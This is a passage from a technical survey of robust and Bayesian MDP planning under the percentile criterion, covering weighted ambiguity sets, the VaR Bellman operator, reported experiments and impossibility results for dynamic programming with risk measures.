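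Changing the weights changes how much of the posterior the ball contains, so the planner has to recompute the radius. The full procedure is to solve the MDP for the posterior mean model, compute the weights from its value function, and measure the weighted distance of each posterior draw from the mean. Sorting these distances gives the new radius, as it did for the ordinary ball. The planner then solves the robust MDP once, with no final test. RSVF needs that test because its sets are safe only for the value functions on its list.

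Behzadian and colleagues also derive frequentist versions. For the L∞ ball, the planner takes the smallest ψ for which

2SA · Σ exp( −2nψ² / wᵢ² ) ≤ δ,

where n is the number of observations of that state and action. The sum has only one term for each next state, so the factor 2^S from the Hoeffding set disappears, although it returns in part for the weighted L1 ball. The formula is valid only if the weights don't depend on the data used to set the size. A planner who computes them from an estimated value function should therefore use separate data for the two steps.

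### The weighted set in the three-outcome example

Behzadian and colleagues illustrate their method with the three-outcome example. With δ = 0.2, they report a guaranteed return of −0.06 for the unweighted L1 ball and 0.16 for a ball with weights proportional to (0.25, 0.25, 1). The 0.16 must reflect sampling or rounding error, because the worst return over a credible region never exceeds the VaR, which is 0.153 here.

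The error is probably larger than this comparison suggests. Probability added to the bad end state has a weight of 1, and probability removed from the good ones has a weight of 0.25. With the weights and size printed in the paper, the opponent can raise the bad-state probability from 0.048 to about 0.13, which gives a return of 0.084. The printed set holds about 79% of the posterior, close to the intended 80%, so a correctly sized set gives almost the same result. The 0.084 return is still much better than the unweighted ball's exact guarantee of about zero.

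The example also shows that the choice of λ can matter. The printed weights correspond to λ = 0. The recommended midpoint, −0.375, is equally far from 0.25 and −1, so all three weights would be equal and the L1 ball would not change. The same happens whenever the next states have only two different values.

The L∞ ball does better here. The median of the three rewards is 0.25, so the formula puts all the weight on the bad end state. The resulting set limits only the probability of that state, to between 0.003 and 0.092, and guarantees a return of 0.135. This is less than 0.153 because the set is centred on the mean and so also excludes some very favourable models. About 5.6% of the posterior lies below the interval and 14.4% above it, but only models above it can return less than the guarantee. RSVF avoids this loss in this example because its set doesn't have to contain 80% of the posterior.

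### Results in five test problems

Behzadian and colleagues tested their sets on RiverSwim, machine replacement, population control, inventory management and cart-pole, a control task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The table gives the Bayesian results for δ = 0.05. Each entry is a loss, calculated as the gap between the guaranteed return and the best return under the posterior mean model, divided by the absolute value of that best return. A loss of 0.25 means the planner can guarantee 75% of the return expected under the mean model. Losses can exceed 1 in the machine and population problems because the returns there are negative.

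| Problem | Unweighted L1 | Weighted L1 | Unweighted L∞ | Weighted L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| Population control | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.50 | 3.10 |
| Inventory management | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

Weighting reduced the loss in every problem, by a factor of 2.8 on average (a geometric mean), but the benefit varied widely across problems. In inventory management, the weighted L1 ball raised the guaranteed return from about 4 to 15, which was still less than a tenth of the return of 163 under the mean model.

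For frequentist sets, the average factor was 1.6, and most of this came from RiverSwim and machine replacement. The L1 loss fell from 5.83 to 1.05 in machine replacement, but only from 0.78 to 0.77 in cart-pole.

The paper's cart-pole figures are also inconsistent. Its appendix gives guaranteed returns of 3.82 and 8.25, compared with 11.11 under the mean model. These correspond to losses of 0.66 and 0.26, not 0.77 and 0.12. With the appendix figures for all five problems, the average Bayesian improvement is about 2.3 instead of 2.8.

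A more serious problem is that the appendix describes using only 20 posterior draws. Even if the planner takes the largest of the 20 distances as the radius, the ball leaves out about 1/21 of the posterior on average. Dividing the 5% allowed error among RiverSwim's 12 state-action pairs permits only 1/240 for each. If the posteriors are independent, the probability that all 12 balls contain their true vectors is about 56%, well short of 95%. The table is therefore better evidence about the shape of the sets than about the returns a planner could guarantee.

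The 2019 experiments by Russel and colleagues support the claim about shape, because they used 10,000 draws and 100 observations for each state and action. At 95% confidence, weighting the L1 ball raised the guaranteed return on RiverSwim from 2,278 to 21,591. In the population problem, where returns are negative, the guarantee improved from −107,348 to −7,552. It rose less in the other two problems, from 295 to 419 in inventory management and from 23.9 to 26.4 in cart-pole.

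Russel and colleagues also compared the L1 and L∞ norms on a single transition to five states. When the values rose steadily from 1 to 5, weighting helped with both norms. When four states had a value of 0 and the fifth had a value of −5, the L∞ ball could give a higher guarantee than the L1 ball. The same pattern appears in the three-outcome example, where a single bad state determines the return.

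Behzadian and colleagues also tried choosing the weights with a second-order cone program that minimizes a tighter bound on the span of the L1 ball, but it produced a lower Bayesian guarantee than the simple formula in all five problems. On cart-pole, for example, the guaranteed return was 4.20, compared with 8.25 from the formula and 3.82 without weights. Reducing the bound on the span for a ball of fixed size does not ensure a higher guarantee, because the planner then has to enlarge or shrink the ball to restore its probability.

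Weighted balls are still more conservative than necessary because they are built to contain the true model. As the Gaussian calculation showed, this extra conservatism grows with the number of possible next states for any shape of credible region, so better weights can't remove it. RSVF avoids it but may have to fall back on credible regions if its search doesn't end. Both methods also use sets of a fixed form, although for any given value function the planner needs only one number from each set, the floor g(v). RSVF already computes this number from the posterior draws before it builds a ball.

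## Replacing the set by a quantile at each step, 2023

RSVF has to build a ball because the final value function is not known in advance. At NeurIPS 2023, Lobo and colleagues presented a method that needs no ball. At every pass of dynamic programming, it uses posterior draws to compute the quantile of the next-step value for each state and action under the current value function, and takes that quantile as the worst case.

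### The VaR Bellman operator

For a state s, an action a and a value function v, let w be the vector with entries w(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of each next state. Under a transition vector p, the action is worth p · w. Since p is uncertain, p · w has a posterior distribution, and the VaR Bellman operator replaces it by its α-quantile:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of VaR_α[ p · w ], with p following the posterior.

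Here α is the failure probability allowed for one step, which is generally smaller than the failure probability δ for the whole return.

In the machine replacement example, after eight periods without a breakdown, the posterior for the breakdown probability is Beta(1, 9), and its 95% quantile is 0.283. A broken machine is worth nothing. If a working machine is worth v, then with α = 0.05 running it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.717v, and maintaining it is worth 0.4 + 0.9v. Starting from v = 0, running has the higher value for the first five passes, as v rises to 1, 1.65, 2.06, 2.33 and 2.50. On the sixth pass, maintenance is worth 2.65 and running 2.62, so the operator switches to maintenance, and v then climbs to 4. The operator therefore selects maintenance, the policy with the best 95% floor, whereas Delage and Mannor's approximation chose to run the machine.

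Convergence depends on two properties of quantiles. First, if u is at least as large as v in every state, the next-step value under u is at least as large for every model, and so is its quantile, which makes the operator T monotone. Second, adding a constant c to every entry of v adds γc to the next-step value under every model, and therefore to the quantile. If u and v differ by at most c in every state, then v ≤ u + c, so Tv ≤ Tu + γc. Exchanging u and v gives Tu ≤ Tv + γc. T is therefore a contraction with factor γ, and applying it repeatedly converges to a single fixed point, as with the robust Bellman operator.

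### A lower bound for each policy

For a fixed deterministic policy π, let V̂ be the fixed point of the operator without the maximum over actions. Lobo and colleagues prove that if α = δ/S, where S is the number of states, then

for every π, Pr( V̂(s) ≤ V(s) for every state s | data ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where V is the true value function of π. In each state, the true next-step value p · w falls below its own α-quantile with posterior probability at most α. By the union bound, this happens in at least one of the S states with probability at most Sα = δ. Otherwise the one-step update with quantiles is no higher than the true update at V̂, and the lemma behind RSVF gives V̂ ≤ V.

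The fixed point V̂ always passes the test that RSVF applies at the end of each round, because the operator computes every quantile at V̂ itself. RSVF could fail that test indefinitely. With the maximum, the operator finds the deterministic policy with the highest V̂ in every state. The planner can promise that policy's V̂ at the start, which is a lower bound on the percentile criterion. This bound can fall short of the optimum, partly because the proof bounds the value of every state, while the planner only needs a bound on the return from the start.

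If the three-outcome transition is one of the 900 pairs in the inventory problem, dividing δ by S instead of SA gives an α of 1/600 and raises the floor from −0.23 to −0.09. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline RL*, a poster by Lobo, Cousins and colleagues on the same method, divides δ by 2SA, which allows one failure in 36,000. A planner who needs a guarantee for only one deterministic policy can also divide δ by S with RSVF or credible regions, so the improvement does not come from the quantile. States with known transitions need no share of δ, which is why the machine example could use the full 5%.

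Lobo and colleagues state the theorem for randomized policies too, but their proof uses a single action in each state. If a policy mixes several actions in one state, each action's quantile may fail on different models, so the failure probabilities can add up to more than α. The algorithm is unaffected because it returns a deterministic policy.

### The hidden half-space

The operator still solves a robust MDP, though the planner never has to write down the ambiguity set. For a given value function, the set for one state and action is

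H(v) = { q : q · w ≥ VaR_α[ p · w ] },

the part of the probability simplex on or above the quantile. The lowest value of q · w over this set is the quantile itself. When v changes, w changes, and the half-space turns and shifts with it. At the fixed point it stops moving, and Lobo and colleagues show that the resulting policy is optimal for an ordinary rectangular robust MDP with those final half-spaces as its ambiguity sets.

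The paper's main text defines the half-space with v, but the proof uses w. The difference matters when rewards depend on the next state. In the three-outcome example, all the end states have a value of zero, so the half-space defined with v would contain every model, and the worst return would be −1. The half-space defined with w contains only the models in which the bad end state has a probability of at most 0.077, and gives the exact floor of 0.153.

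The half-space K(v) that Petrik and Russell use in RSVF has the same boundary as H(v), apart from the different split of δ, but it contains the models at or below the quantile instead of those at or above it. In the earlier example with the Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) posterior, RSVF searched for one ball that touched the half-spaces of two value functions. The VaR operator would use p₃ ≥ 0.288 for the value function (0, 0, 1) and 2p₁ + p₂ ≥ 0.550 for (2, 1, 0), and never has to combine the two constraints.

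Each hidden set H(v) is itself a credible region, because by the definition of a quantile it contains the true transition vector with probability at least 1 − α. It is often a large one, so Lobo and colleagues' description of these sets as smaller than credible regions needs qualification. In the three-outcome example, the half-space H(v) covers about 15% of the simplex by area, while the 80% credible ball covers about 10%. Yet the half-space gives a guarantee of 0.153, and the ball gives a guarantee of about zero. The guarantee depends on where the set's boundary lies in the direction of w, and the half-space extends only as far as necessary in that direction and without limit in the others.

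### The comparison with credible regions in large samples

A fair comparison of size requires a single set that works for every value function. With enough data, the half-spaces for all possible value functions intersect in Gupta's smallest ellipsoid, whose radius is Φ⁻¹(1 − α) posterior standard deviations.

Lobo and colleagues adapt Gupta's lower bound on the size of credible regions to the sets in an MDP. In the large-sample limit, no credible region for a state and action fits inside this ellipsoid enlarged by a factor

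ξ < √(χ²_{S−1, 1−α}) / Φ⁻¹(1 − α),

where the numerator contains the (1 − α)-quantile of the χ² distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. (The prose of the paper describes the right-hand side as the ratio of the VaR set to the credible region, which is the wrong way round.)

In an MDP the split of δ reduces this advantage. With 30 possible next states, the ratio is about 4.0 when both sets use α = 0.05 and about 2.6 when both use α = 0.05/30. The credible region still extends between four and five standard deviations farther than the ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid has grown from 1.6 to 2.9 standard deviations. The advantage is also smaller when the prior allows fewer next states. In RiverSwim a swimmer can reach at most three positions in one step, and if the prior excludes all others, the ratio at α = 0.05/5 is only 1.3.

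The theorem also doesn't identify the direction in which a credible region is too wide. The region may be much too wide along some value functions but almost exactly right along the one the planner ends up with. Behzadian and colleagues designed their weighted balls with this goal, and the half-space H(v) achieves it perfectly for one value function. The theorem rules out a credible region that is tight for all value functions at once, so it doesn't by itself determine how much return a well-shaped region will lose in a particular problem.

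### How much return the method can lose

Let y\* again be the best floor under the percentile criterion, and let ρ̂ be the return that the VaR operator promises with α = δ/S. For δ below one half, Lobo and colleagues prove that

y\* − ρ̂ ≤ max over s, a of ( VaR_{1−(1−δ)/S}[ p · w ] − VaR_{δ/S}[ p · w ] ) / (1 − γ),

where w comes from the final value function. The first term is a high quantile of the next-step value and the second is the low quantile that the operator uses. The high quantile comes from another union bound. With posterior probability at least δ, the next-step value stays at or below it in all S states under the best policy's actions. On those models the best policy earns at most ρ̂ plus the bound, so no higher floor can hold with probability 1 − δ.

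If only one state has uncertain transitions, S can be set to 1. The two quantiles then coincide and the bound is zero, which is correct for the three-outcome example. The earlier span-based bound allowed a loss of 2.5 in that example. For a Gaussian posterior with 30 states, 30 actions and δ = 0.05, the two quantiles are about 4.8 standard deviations apart, while the span of a credible ellipsoid at δ/(SA) is about 16.5. Both bounds divide these widths by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9 even the smaller bound allows a loss of 48 standard deviations of a single step's value.

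With N observations, the possible loss shrinks like 1/√N as N grows. Lobo and colleagues bound the limit of √N(y\* − ρ̂) by

√(8 ln(S/δ)) · σ / (1 − γ),

where σ/√N is approximately the largest posterior standard deviation of any next-step value. For a fixed σ the number of states enters only through a logarithm, so the loss grows much more slowly with S than the radius of a credible region does.

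### The algorithm and the number of draws

The planner draws M complete transition models from the posterior at the start and keeps them throughout. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Set the value of every state to zero.
2. For each state and action, compute the next-step value p · w under each of the M models.
3. Take the α-quantile of these M numbers.
4. Give each state the highest quantile among its actions, and record that action as the policy.
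5. Repeat from step 2 until no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/γ.

Because the draws stay the same from pass to pass, the sampled operator is also a contraction, and the stopping rule leaves an error of at most ε relative to the operator's fixed point. If rewards are at most 1 in size, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the algorithm needs at most 66 passes. Quickselect finds the quantile without sorting, in time proportional to M on average. One pass therefore takes time of order S²AM, or about two million multiplications for the inventory problem with 80 models. RSVF solves a linear program for every state and action in each round.

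The accuracy of the promise depends on M. To estimate one quantile to within ε with probability 1 − ζ, Lobo and colleagues show that for small ε it is enough to draw about

M = ln(2/ζ) / (2η²ε²)

models, where η is the posterior density of the next-step value at the quantile. For the three-outcome transition at α = 0.2, an error of 0.01 with 95% probability requires about 1,530 draws. At α = 1/600 the density in the tail is about 94 times lower, and the formula gives nearly 14 million. This is far too pessimistic because the underlying inequality controls the error at all quantiles simultaneously. The usual large-sample formula for a single quantile gives about 47,000, which is still a large number for a method whose experiments used 80 or 800 models.

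### Variants of the quantile

If the posterior is Gaussian, the planner can skip the sorting and subtract Φ⁻¹(1 − α) standard deviations from the mean of p · w, as in the cone program. Lobo and colleagues call this version VaRN. They also give a bound for sub-Gaussian posteriors, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. This bound replaces Φ⁻¹(1 − α) with √(2 ln(1/α)), which raises the multiplier from 1.64 to 2.45 at α = 0.05.

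VaRN can set its floor too high when the posterior is skewed. At α = 0.05, it gives the three-outcome transition a floor of 0.097, and the true return falls below that with probability 7.4%. At α = 1/600, the floor is 0.024 and the probability is 1.9%, about eleven times the permitted rate. Splitting δ among many states requires quantiles from the part of the tail where the Gaussian approximation is least accurate, so VaRN reduces the number of draws but weakens the guarantee.

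Lobo and colleagues suggested CVaR as another alternative, hoping it would make correlations between the transitions of different states and actions easier to handle. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses CVaR inside the Bellman equation for a planner who keeps collecting data. In each episode, the planner draws models from the current posterior and uses them to estimate the CVaR of the next-step value. The random draws also make the planner explore. CVaR gives a lower guarantee than VaR, but its implicit ambiguity set doesn't depend on the value function. The set always consists of the weighted averages of posterior models in which no model's weight exceeds 1/α times its posterior probability.

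A planner who is still learning may want to seek risk rather than avoid it. Song and colleagues use the same quantile operator online and allow both low and high values of α. A low α penalizes actions with uncertain transitions, while a high α rewards them and so encourages exploration. For the three-outcome transition, the 20% quantile is 0.153 and the 80% quantile is 0.236, compared with a mean of 0.190. As the posterior narrows, both quantiles approach the mean and the choice of α matters less.

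### Experiments with nine methods

Lobo and colleagues compared the sampled operator (VaR) and VaRN with seven other methods. Four use credible regions that are L1 or L∞ balls, each with and without the weights from *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*. Two use Hoeffding sets, one plain and one optimized. The last, soft-robust, maximizes the average return over the posterior and has no probabilistic guarantee. The comparison omits RSVF, the closest predecessor.

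The test problems are RiverSwim with five states and two actions, the inventory problem, and a pest population model with 50 states and five actions. The population problem has a small and a large version, which differ in the number of posterior draws. For each problem, Lobo and colleagues sampled one dataset, formed a posterior from Dirichlet priors and drew two separate collections of models from it. They repeatedly selected a random 80% of the first collection as a training set and trained one policy per method on each set. There were ten training sets of 80 models, except in the large population problem, which had nine sets of 800. They computed every policy's return on the models in the second collection, which numbered 700 for RiverSwim, 200 for inventory, 100 for the small population problem and 1,000 for the large one.

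The score is the δ-quantile of a policy's return over the test models. It can rank policies by their near-worst-case return, but it does not show whether each method's guaranteed return was correct. The table gives the results for δ = 0.05 with 95% confidence intervals. Higher scores are better, and the population returns are negative because they represent costs.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small | Population, large |
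|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 68.5 ± 5.1 | 458.0 ± 0.7 | −3,102 ± 430 | −4,577 ± 147 |
| VaRN | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 452.8 ± 0.0 | −4,006 ± 9 | −4,570 ± 39 |
| Credible region, L1 | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 369.7 ± 0.0 | −5,615 ± 80 | −6,013 ± 1,178 |
| Credible region, L∞ | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 199.4 ± 39.0 | −7,909 ± 42 | −9,034 ± 84 |
| Credible region, weighted L1 | 67.9 ± 3.8 | 454.1 ± 4.2 | −5,290 ± 1,084 | −5,408 ± 225 |
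| Credible region, weighted L∞ | 67.3 ± 0.0 | 199.4 ± 39.0 | −7,712 ± 56 | −8,378 ± 126 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 460.6 ± 0.0 | −3,647 ± 95 | −6,933 ± 154 |
| Hoeffding, plain | 51.5 ± 6.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −8,648 ± 60 | −9,127 ± 141 |
| Hoeffding, optimized | 50.8 ± 4.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −8,640 ± 2 | −9,164 ± 14 |

The population problems provide the clearest evidence for the quantile method. In the large problem, VaR and VaRN are indistinguishable, and both beat the best credible region by about 830. In the small problem, VaR leads the weighted L1 ball by about 2,200. Its lead over soft-robust is less certain because their intervals nearly overlap.

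The other two problems show much less. On RiverSwim, four methods have the same score with no variation, which suggests that they found the same policy, and VaR's small lead is well within its error. On inventory, VaR is far ahead of the plain L1 ball but only four points ahead of the weighted one, and their intervals overlap, so good weights recovered nearly all of the plain ball's loss. Soft-robust scored slightly higher than VaR, by more than the reported error.

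These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The training sets overlap heavily because they come from the same collection, and all the policies for a problem are evaluated on the same test models. In the small population problem, the 5% quantile depends on about five of the 100 test models.

Lobo and colleagues do not say whether they divided δ among the states when they trained the policies. If they did, the quantile at δ = 0.05 was the lowest of the 80 or 800 values in every problem. On average, 1/81 of the posterior lies below the lowest of 80 draws. This adds up to 37% over the 30 inventory states, so the union bound would still not support a 95% guarantee. If they used α = 0.05 in every state, the union bound gives no guarantee at all for the inventory problem.

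They repeated the experiments with larger failure probabilities, and soft-robust improved relative to the quantile methods.

| δ | Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small | Population, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | VaR | 83.5 ± 11.8 | 475.0 ± 0.7 | −1,878 ± 105 | −3,338 ± 213 |
| 0.15 | VaRN | 92.3 ± 11.8 | 472.5 ± 2.2 | −2,271 ± 166 | −3,141 ± 123 |
| 0.15 | Soft-robust | 115.3 ± 1.2 | 477.8 ± 0.0 | −2,053 ± 78 | −3,869 ± 125 |
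| 0.3 | VaR | 100.3 ± 17.2 | 483.1 ± 0.4 | −1,118 ± 240 | −1,850 ± 191 |
| 0.3 | VaRN | 123.8 ± 15.3 | 482.9 ± 1.2 | −1,514 ± 25 | −1,785 ± 126 |
| 0.3 | Soft-robust | 165.2 ± 0.5 | 484.5 ± 0.0 | −692 ± 55 | −1,565 ± 76 |

At δ = 0.3, soft-robust has the highest score in all four problems, with a large lead on RiverSwim. Lobo and colleagues suggest that a policy chosen for its average return does well when the planner needs less protection. They add that soft-robust offers no guarantee against bad cases. However, a planner with a posterior can easily supply one by computing a fixed policy's return on fresh posterior draws and estimating its VaR, as the experiment does. The planner could therefore train policies by several methods, compare their quantiles on one set of draws, and estimate the best policy's VaR on another.

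## What step-by-step computation cannot deliver

The VaR operator takes the exact quantile of the next-step value in each state, so no ambiguity set can give a higher lower bound for a single step at the same confidence. The planner, however, wants a lower bound on the return of the whole run, and adding up the quantiles of the steps usually gives a lower figure than the quantile of their sum. In 2026, Benyamine and colleagues proved that a better operator can't eliminate this difference, because no Bellman equation over the states alone gives the VaR of the return in every MDP.

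### Adding up quantiles

Suppose a system passes through T states in turn and never returns to any of them. The planner doesn't know the transition probabilities, so the expected reward of each step is uncertain too. Let these expected rewards be independent under the posterior, each Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, and leave out discounting. Independent errors partly cancel, so the return has mean Tm and standard deviation σ√T. If z is the normal quantile for confidence 1 − δ, the VaR of the return is

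Tm − zσ√T.

The VaR operator subtracts zσ at every step and arrives at

Tm − zσT,

as if every step turned out as badly as its own δ-quantile at the same time. To certify the result, the planner must also divide δ among the T states, which makes z larger. The table shows how much each calculation subtracts from the mean return at δ = 0.05, in units of σ.

| Uncertain steps | Quantile of the total | Sum of step quantiles, 5% each | Sum of step quantiles, 5%/T each |
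|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 25 | 8.2 | 41.1 | 72.0 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 164.5 | 329.1 |

With 25 steps, the certified floor is more than 14 posterior standard deviations below the mean return, although 1.645 would be enough. The planner could safely skip dividing δ in this example, but not in general. Suppose each of the 25 steps has a 4% posterior probability of being disastrous. The possible disaster doesn't affect any step's 5% quantile, yet the probability that at least one step is disastrous is 64%.

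Discounting limits how much more the step quantiles subtract than the quantile of the total. In a very long chain with discount factor γ, they subtract √((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)) times as much, before any division of δ. This factor is 4.4 for γ = 0.9 and 14.1 for γ = 0.99.

The loss also depends on how many separate unknowns there are. In the machine replacement example, the same breakdown probability governs every period, so if it is high in the first period, it is high in all later ones. Because errors can't cancel, the step-by-step value of running the machine is 2.82, exactly its 95% floor.

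### Two conditions for dynamic programming

Benyamine and colleagues study a general version of the planner's problem. The posterior makes a policy's return a random quantity, and a risk measure Ψ reduces its distribution to one number. If Ψ is VaR, the objective is the percentile criterion. If Ψ is the lowest possible return, the problem is a robust MDP whose ambiguity set contains every model that the posterior allows.

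A model is static if the transition probabilities are drawn once for the whole run, as the percentile criterion assumes, and resampled if they are drawn independently at every step.

For a stationary policy π, let V(s) be Ψ applied to the return from state s. The first condition for dynamic programming is that V satisfies

V(s) = Ψ[ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · ( r(s, π(s), s′) + γV(s′) ) ]

in every state. (For a randomized policy, the right-hand side also averages over actions.) The second condition asks the same of the best achievable values, with a maximum over policies on the right. A risk measure passes only if the equation holds in every MDP where the uncertainty about different states is independent and the set of possible models is convex. Without those two restrictions, even the worst case would fail.

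If a monotone risk measure meets both conditions, and adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to Ψ, then some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. The planner can find it by applying the Bellman operator repeatedly.

A two-state example shows how the posterior mean fails. In the state Start, the system earns 1 at each step and stays there with probability X. Otherwise it moves to End and earns nothing more. The planner's distribution for X is uniform between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 1/2.

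In the static model, the return for a given X is 1/(1 − X/2). Its average over X is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. Putting this number into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives

1 + ½ · ½ · 1.386 ≈ 1.347,

so the equation doesn't hold. Its only solution is 4/3, which is the correct mean return for the resampled model. The two models differ because surviving one step is evidence that X is high. The system survives two steps with probability E[X²] = 1/3 in the static model, but only (1/2)² = 1/4 in the resampled one.

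The Bellman equation happens to give the correct VaR in this example, about 1.026. The return rises with X, so its 5% quantile is the return at X = 0.05. The equation gives the wrong VaR for the chain of independent steps, although it would give the correct mean there.

### Which risk measures survive

The theorem of Benyamine and colleagues covers non-constant risk measures that are law-invariant and monotone. A law-invariant measure depends only on the probability distribution of the return. A monotone measure never falls when the return rises under every model. Of these measures, only the worst case and the best case satisfy either condition for static models. For resampled models, the expectation does as well.

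The proof begins with a small MDP that has only one policy. The start state leads to a left branch with probability Z and to a right branch with probability 1 − Z. The branches have uncertain returns X and Y, and all three quantities are independent. The Bellman equation then requires

Ψ[ γ(ZX + (1 − Z)Y) ] = Ψ[ γ(Z·Ψ[X] + (1 − Z)·Ψ[Y]) ].

Most of the argument follows from this equation:

1. Applying it to constants shows that Ψ leaves a certain return unchanged. Setting Z = 1 then shows that scaling the return scales Ψ by the same factor.
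2. Setting Z = 1/2 gives Ψ[X + Y] = Ψ[X] + Ψ[Y] for independent X and Y. This already rules out VaR and CVaR. For two independent standard normal returns at δ = 0.05, the VaR of the sum is −2.33, but the two VaRs add up to −3.29. The corresponding figures for CVaR are −2.92 and −4.13.
3. A representation theorem from economics describes every monotone, law-invariant measure that adds up in this way. Each is a weighted average of the quantities (1/a) · ln E[exp(aX)], where a ranges from minus infinity (the worst case) through zero (the mean) to plus infinity (the best case).
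4. Multiplying the return by λ has the effect of replacing each a by λa. By step 1, the weights must stay the same under any such stretching, so all the weight has to lie on the worst case, the mean and the best case.
5. Setting Y = 0 and letting Z vary gives Ψ[ZX] = Ψ[Z] · Ψ[X] for nonnegative returns, which excludes mixtures. If Ψ is half the worst case plus half the mean, and X and Z are uniform between 0 and 1, the left side is 1/8 and the right side is 1/16.
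6. The two-state example eliminates the mean for static models.

The paper also replaces monotonicity with a continuity requirement, under which a small change in the quantiles of the return changes Ψ only slightly. By steps 1 and 2, the average of many independent copies of X has the same Ψ as X. That average converges to the mean of X, so Ψ must be the mean, which works only for resampled models.

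No fixed confidence level inside the operator makes it exact for VaR in every MDP, and this includes the adjusted level that the VaR operator uses when it divides δ by S. Benyamine and colleagues found that if one risk measure defines the objective and another defines the operator, the equation can hold in every MDP only if the two measures are the same. A planner can still tune the level to suit a particular problem.

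None of this invalidates the guarantees from credible regions or from the VaR operator. They are lower bounds, and the theorem concerns equality.

### Policies that remember

Without a Bellman equation, the planner also has no guarantee that a stationary policy is good enough. In a static model, the history of the run carries information about the true model that a stationary policy can't use.

The earlier MDP has a good state G, a bad state B and γ = 0.9. The planner now considers q, the probability that a₁ leads to G, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Action a₂ leads to G exactly when a₁ doesn't. At δ = 0.05, any guarantee has to hold in both models.

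Always taking the same action guarantees a return of 0. Tossing a fair coin at every visit to s₀ guarantees 2.37, the most that any stationary policy can achieve. The planner can do better by tossing the coin only once, then repeating the chosen action forever if it leads to G and switching to the other action if it doesn't. This policy returns 4.74 if the first action leads to G and 3.84 otherwise, so its expected return is 4.29 in both models. The VaR operator gives a guarantee of 0 because it evaluates each action separately, and either may lead to B.

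Meraklı and Küçükyavuz attribute the failure of the Bellman optimality equation to the requirement that the same policy be used in every model. The values of a fixed policy still satisfy an ordinary Bellman equation within each model, but the planner cannot choose the best action for each model separately.

### Accepting a nested criterion

The simplest response is to keep a step-by-step calculation and accept what it measures. *Bayesian risk MDPs* are a family of methods designed to do this. They apply a risk measure to the uncertain value of each step, add the result to the reward from the step before, and apply the risk measure again. *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations* (2023) uses this nested form rather than a single risk measure on the total reward because the nested form has a recursive equation. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* notes that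 some deterministic policy is optimal under the nested form.

A nested criterion isn't law-invariant, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but its value is harder to interpret because it can differ between policies whose returns have the same distribution. In the chain of 25 steps, the return has a standard deviation of 5σ. A single uncertain step with that standard deviation gives the same distribution of returns. At δ = 0.05, nested VaR subtracts 8.2σ from the mean for the single step and 41.1σ for the chain. A planner who compares policies this way will favour those whose uncertainty comes from fewer states, even when the overall risk is the same.

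### Enlarging the state

When the planner knows the transition probabilities and the only risk comes from random outcomes, adding one number to the state often restores a Bellman equation. Benyamine and colleagues mention adding the current risk level for VaR and the accumulated reward for CVaR. When the model is unknown, the state also needs to include what the run has revealed about the model.

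Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, therefore add the posterior itself to the state. They work with costs over a finite number of steps. If μ is the current posterior over the unknown parameters θ, their equation is

Vₜ(s, μ) = min over a of Ψ[ E( C + Vₜ₊₁(s′, μ′) | θ ) ], with θ following μ,

where C is the cost of the step and μ′ is the posterior after observing the transition. The chosen action can now depend on everything the planner has learned, as it did in the policy that tossed one coin.

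The main reason to nest the risk measure is time consistency, which means that a plan chosen at the start remains optimal as data arrive. The percentile criterion lacks this property. At δ = 0.05, the best plan may ignore how it performs under a group of models with a total probability of 4%. If the first few transitions show that one of those models is correct, the planner will no longer want to follow it.

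The number of enlarged states quickly becomes unmanageable. One state-action pair with three possible next states has 231 possible Dirichlet posteriors after 20 new observations. If the 20 observations are split equally between two such pairs, there are 4,356 possible combinations of posteriors. For CVaR, Lin and colleagues represent the value as the minimum of a set of functions of the posterior, a technique from problems with hidden states. The number of functions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so they derive an approximation that keeps the number constant.

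Their paper also gives an inequality in which nested CVaR assigns at least as high a cost as CVaR applied once, but states the opposite in the next sentence. The inequality holds only if the single CVaR averages later costs over the updated posterior. If the unknown model is fixed, nested CVaR can slightly understate the risk.

For example, suppose a machine is faulty with probability 0.1. A faulty machine breaks down with probability 0.5 in each period, and a sound one never does. A breakdown costs nothing in the first period and 2 in the second. The average expected cost over the worst half of the posterior is 0.2. The nested calculation, which updates the posterior after the first period, understates this as 0.195. A planner who needs a certified figure should therefore check the policy against the posterior directly.

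### Optimizing the criterion itself

The planner can also search over policies directly, without a Bellman equation for the criterion, and estimate each candidate's VaR from posterior draws.

Meraklı and Küçükyavuz formulate the search as an integer program. Each sampled model has its own value function and a binary variable that equals 1 if the policy must meet the floor under that model. The models whose variable equals 1 must have a total probability of at least 1 − δ, and all models share the same policy. For deterministic policies, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program. Randomized policies add products of variables, and most solvers then guarantee only a local optimum.

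They also derive an upper bound on the floor of any single policy, which takes little compute. The planner solves each drawn model separately, as if it were known, and takes the VaR of the resulting best returns. In the example with G and B, this bound is 4.74, so the policy with one coin toss is within 10% of the best possible floor.

Larger problems call for gradient methods. For CVaR, the planner evaluates the current policy on all the draws, selects the δ share with the lowest returns, and adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the average return on those models. This may end at a local maximum. Benyamine and colleagues point out a further practical problem, which is that an optimal stationary policy may not exist. In the example with G and B, even a perfect search over stationary policies would reach only 2.37.

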